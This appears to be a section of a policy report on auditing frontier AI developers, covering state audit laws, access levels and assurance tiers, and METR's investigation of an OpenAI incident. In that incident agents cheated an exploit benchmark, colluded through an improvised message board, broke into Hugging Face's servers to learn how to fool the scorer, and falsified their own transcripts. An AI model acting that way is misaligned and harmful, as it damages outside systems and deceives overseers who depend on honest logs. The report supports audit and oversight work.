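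Checking whether a company follows its own framework also has some value for safety. A company about to release a profitable model has a strong motive to skip a test or reinterpret a limit, and until now only its employees would have known. If developers expect an auditor to read the test log, more of them will probably run the tests. But the safety benefit is limited by what the framework requires, and if the framework is weak, the audit tests little more than the company's honesty.

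California's revisions to its bills moved in the same direction. In an earlier version of SB 813, a covered audit examined whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, it examines internal controls. A verification organisation would have to be able to assess the risks of the system itself, but no developer would have to hire one.

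The June federal draft would go further than either state by also requiring the verifier to assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. Under a similar proposal from Anthropic, an independent evaluator would have access to a company's most capable models and publish a review of its risk report, including any disagreement with the company's estimate of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block a release. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, which makes its support more credible, but it can also afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

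American auditors asked for an opinion on adequacy might, like the European platform auditors, avoid judging the risk and comment on the paperwork instead.

Illinois could take a smaller step without waiting for experts to agree on a limit. It could require the auditor to choose a few of the developer's own safety tests, rerun them on the released model and publish whether the results matched. A company could still set its limit at 20, but readers would know whether its reported result of 15 was true. The state's emergency management agency could propose this change in its first yearly report to legislators, which the Act requires by January 2029 along with any amendments the agency recommends.

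## The investigation at OpenAI and what outside reviewers need to see

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to ask a frontier developer for all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Nobody knows yet how much material that covers. The best evidence so far comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers publish models and model cards.

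### How the agents reached Hugging Face

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

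Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could post messages there as the names of new folders. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained private records before the company shut them out on 13 July.

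OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The breach also fell outside California's incident-reporting rules, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so the public depended on what OpenAI chose to release.

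### Three researchers and seven questions

OpenAI turned to METR, a research organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

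| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven agreed ones, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions | Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the planned repairs were adequate |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July |
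| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, to help with the analysis | The research prototype behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's data stores |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

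OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the breach, so its own researchers couldn't query it either. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. Three of its topics were missing from the seven questions: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

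### What they found, and how nearly they missed some of it

In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway because it would help the group cheat. The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which raised an alert.

Some agents falsified the record of their own actions by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain such false entries, and all the entries the investigators noticed were small tests. This is a problem for any audit that relies on logs, because even a tamper-evident log would not reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it.

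The investigators confirmed these falsifications only on their third visit. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, then 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators took 15 random messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

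Other auditors could use the same check. In the housing allowance example, the auditor could take 100 complaints from claimants whose payments had stopped and see whether each appears in the agency's log. If 70 were missing, she would know that her sample of claims did not represent all claims.

METR acknowledges limits to what the investigators could establish. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they could not rule it out. They also could not rule out that the record had been falsified well enough to escape notice.

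### What OpenAI removed, and what only OpenAI has explained

OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in their private report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype had been trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which the Illinois law doesn't guarantee. But the missing training details would have helped outsiders judge whether other models might behave the same way.

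METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but took no payment, so it avoided the arrangement that had produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. It still depended on OpenAI for access. The investigators write that they knew a company might not invite outsiders again after a bad experience, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would remove much of this pressure, because the next investigation would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

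OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. The report describes the main model as an internal prototype never intended for release, and says that CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI had engaged, helped validate the key findings. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company promised tighter safeguards.

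The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI and a company it engaged to explain why the safeguards failed and whether the new ones will work.

### Kinds of access

Descriptions of an auditor's access usually run from black-box to white-box, with grey-box in between.

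| Access | What the reviewer can see | What she could check in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The answers to her own questions | Whether it gives worse advice to one group than to another |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible word | Whether it was close to giving a different answer |
| White-box | The model's weights and the calculations behind each answer | Whether those calculations contain signs that it is lying |
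| Documents | Test logs, incident reports, records of decisions | Whether the company ran the tests it says it ran |
| Staff | Interviews | Why the company released the model despite a bad result |

The METR team's access is hard to place on this scale. They lacked even black-box access to the main model, but they could read its reasoning in more than a thousand real cases and ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had assembled the data. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. He considers access to people the most important kind.

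Companies have three main reasons for refusing auditors access: rivals could use what an auditor learns, a leak could help criminals or foreign governments, and records may contain customers' private conversations. Even black-box access carries these risks, because someone who collects enough answers can reconstruct parts of a model's training data or train an imitation of it. But a company that sells access to its model already runs that risk with every customer, so it gains little by refusing the same access to an auditor. The case for caution is much stronger for the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

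A company can reduce the danger without refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting auditors work on the company's premises, using monitored computers, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. OpenAI's arrangement with METR was similar. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove some test results without showing the weights.

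### What access, data and computing power are worth

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested a common assumption in debates about access, that an auditor who sees more of a model will always find more. They varied three resources together: access to the model's internals, the number of questions the auditor could ask, and computing power. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's task, in place of a human auditor, and measured computing power by the probe's size. They ran each combination 64 times.

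The researchers trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups. The probe had to estimate each model's unfairness, measured as the gap between the two groups' average predictions, using between 4 and 100 of its answers.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** When the auditor asks about one case, the developer sometimes cheats by returning the model's answer to a different but similar case. A vendor of fraud scores could do this to hide a wrongful flag. The researchers used 1,500 small models, and the probe's task was to identify the honest answers.

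The lie-detection probe processed replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Some of the models' instructions told them to deceive the user about simple facts that they otherwise got right. The probe was not given these instructions.

For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

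| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of more internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness (average error) | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated answers (score) | Rises up to about 100 questions per model, if the probe sees more than the bare answer | Rarely helps | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
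| Lies (score) | Rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Rises by at most 0.035 | Rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |

An error of 0.10 means that the estimated gap is off by ten percentage points, which is nearly as large as the gap in wrongful flags on the housing model card (about 11 points). More answers help because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can see those outputs without examining the model's internals. New York's bias auditors are in this position, so they need complete data on applicants far more than they need a vendor's weights.

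With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe detected manipulation no better than guessing, however many answers it had, because a swapped answer looks just like a genuine one. The model's internal calculations help because they still contain traces of the case it actually processed.

### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do equally good work. Their average results for lie detection come close to this pattern.

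| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor who can't see inside the model but has 3,000 transcripts does nearly as well as one who sees a single layer and has only 100. If a company refuses internal access, the auditor could ask for thirty times as many transcripts and lose little. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers. In the manipulation task, extra transcripts don't make up for the lack of internal access if the auditor sees only the model's answers.

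The figures don't show what a real audit would require. Two of the three tasks used toy models that take five numbers as input, and the researchers trained the probes knowing which answers were dishonest, which an auditor usually doesn't know. When they tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing.

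The experiments are still a good argument against laws that simply promise auditors "access". A legislature could instead specify what each kind of audit requires, such as complete outcome data for a bias audit and internal calculations when the auditor has to rule out deception.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

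| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box access to one system, some documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | That the parts she sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving her | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
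| 3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; early 2027 at best |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks of the computer chips themselves and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; late 2027 at best |

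They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 4 would suit an agreement between rival governments that expect each other to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can assess one system accurately but give a wrong picture of the company, because the auditor has examined the best-behaved product. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, nearly all the agents ran on a prototype that customers never saw, so a level 1 audit of OpenAI's public chatbot could have been accurate and still have missed the danger.

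METR's investigation doesn't fit any of the levels. It was shorter than a level 1 audit, but the investigators saw records more typical of level 2, and they tested whether those records were complete instead of accepting OpenAI's assurance. Because a single label can hide such differences, an Illinois auditor could state her level and also list, for each main conclusion, what she had verified and what she had accepted from the company.

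### A few evaluators inside or many researchers outside

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said he would welcome them. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement.

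Evaluators with internal access can examine things that aren't visible from outside. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, four companies shared their most capable internal models and much non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, which nobody could determine by questioning a public chatbot.

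But evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to share their views. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was a recipe for "cultural capture". The companies also choose the evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have questioned some evaluators' independence because of their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

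The right to publish is also in dispute. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, though Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company which tests to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues instead want a secure environment in which the company can't observe the tests. Another proposal would stop evaluators from working at two companies at once, which seems a more reasonable condition for deep access.

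Outside researchers have less to look at, but there can be many more of them, and they can try languages, professions and uses that a small team would not think of. They may also see more natural behaviour. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but evaluators inside a company might see more cautious behaviour than other users do.

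The choice between outside reviewers and evaluators inside the company depends on the risk. Outsiders are likely to find more of the problems that appear in ordinary use, such as unfair treatment of some group, because many answers are more useful than deep access for finding them. A few people inside will find more dangerous internal models and hidden incidents than any number of outsiders. If lawmakers could fund only one group, the Hugging Face breach is a strong reason to start with evaluators inside the company. Lawmakers could limit capture by having a public body appoint these evaluators for fixed terms and by letting outsiders suggest tests for them to run.

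### Legal protection for researchers nobody invited

Outside researchers also need to be able to work without fear of retaliation from the company they study. To find out whether a chatbot would help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for help that the company's terms of use may forbid. The company could close her account or threaten to sue, so she may decide to study something else, which would make the most embarrassing faults less likely to come out.

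Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a rule that would shield people from legal action for good-faith safety research and auditing that follows established good practice. Narrow conditions could mostly prevent criminals from escaping liability by claiming to be researchers after getting caught, and careless researchers from escaping it when they hurt someone. The law could protect someone who tests a model through her own account, collects no more personal data than she needs and tells the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. It would not protect anyone who broke into another organisation's servers, and anyone a researcher injured could still sue her. Lawmakers could also borrow the European system of vetting researchers who want platform data, though compulsory vetting would exclude some journalists and amateurs who find real faults.

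Protection from lawsuits would not be enough if automatic filters still blocked the research. OpenAI invited the METR team, but its cybersecurity filters interfered with the team's analysis until the company provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. The team describes access to that version as crucial to its work. Uninvited researchers have nobody to ask for such access. Companies could offer vetted researchers similar accounts, with limits on the most dangerous requests, and publish how many applications they refuse and why.
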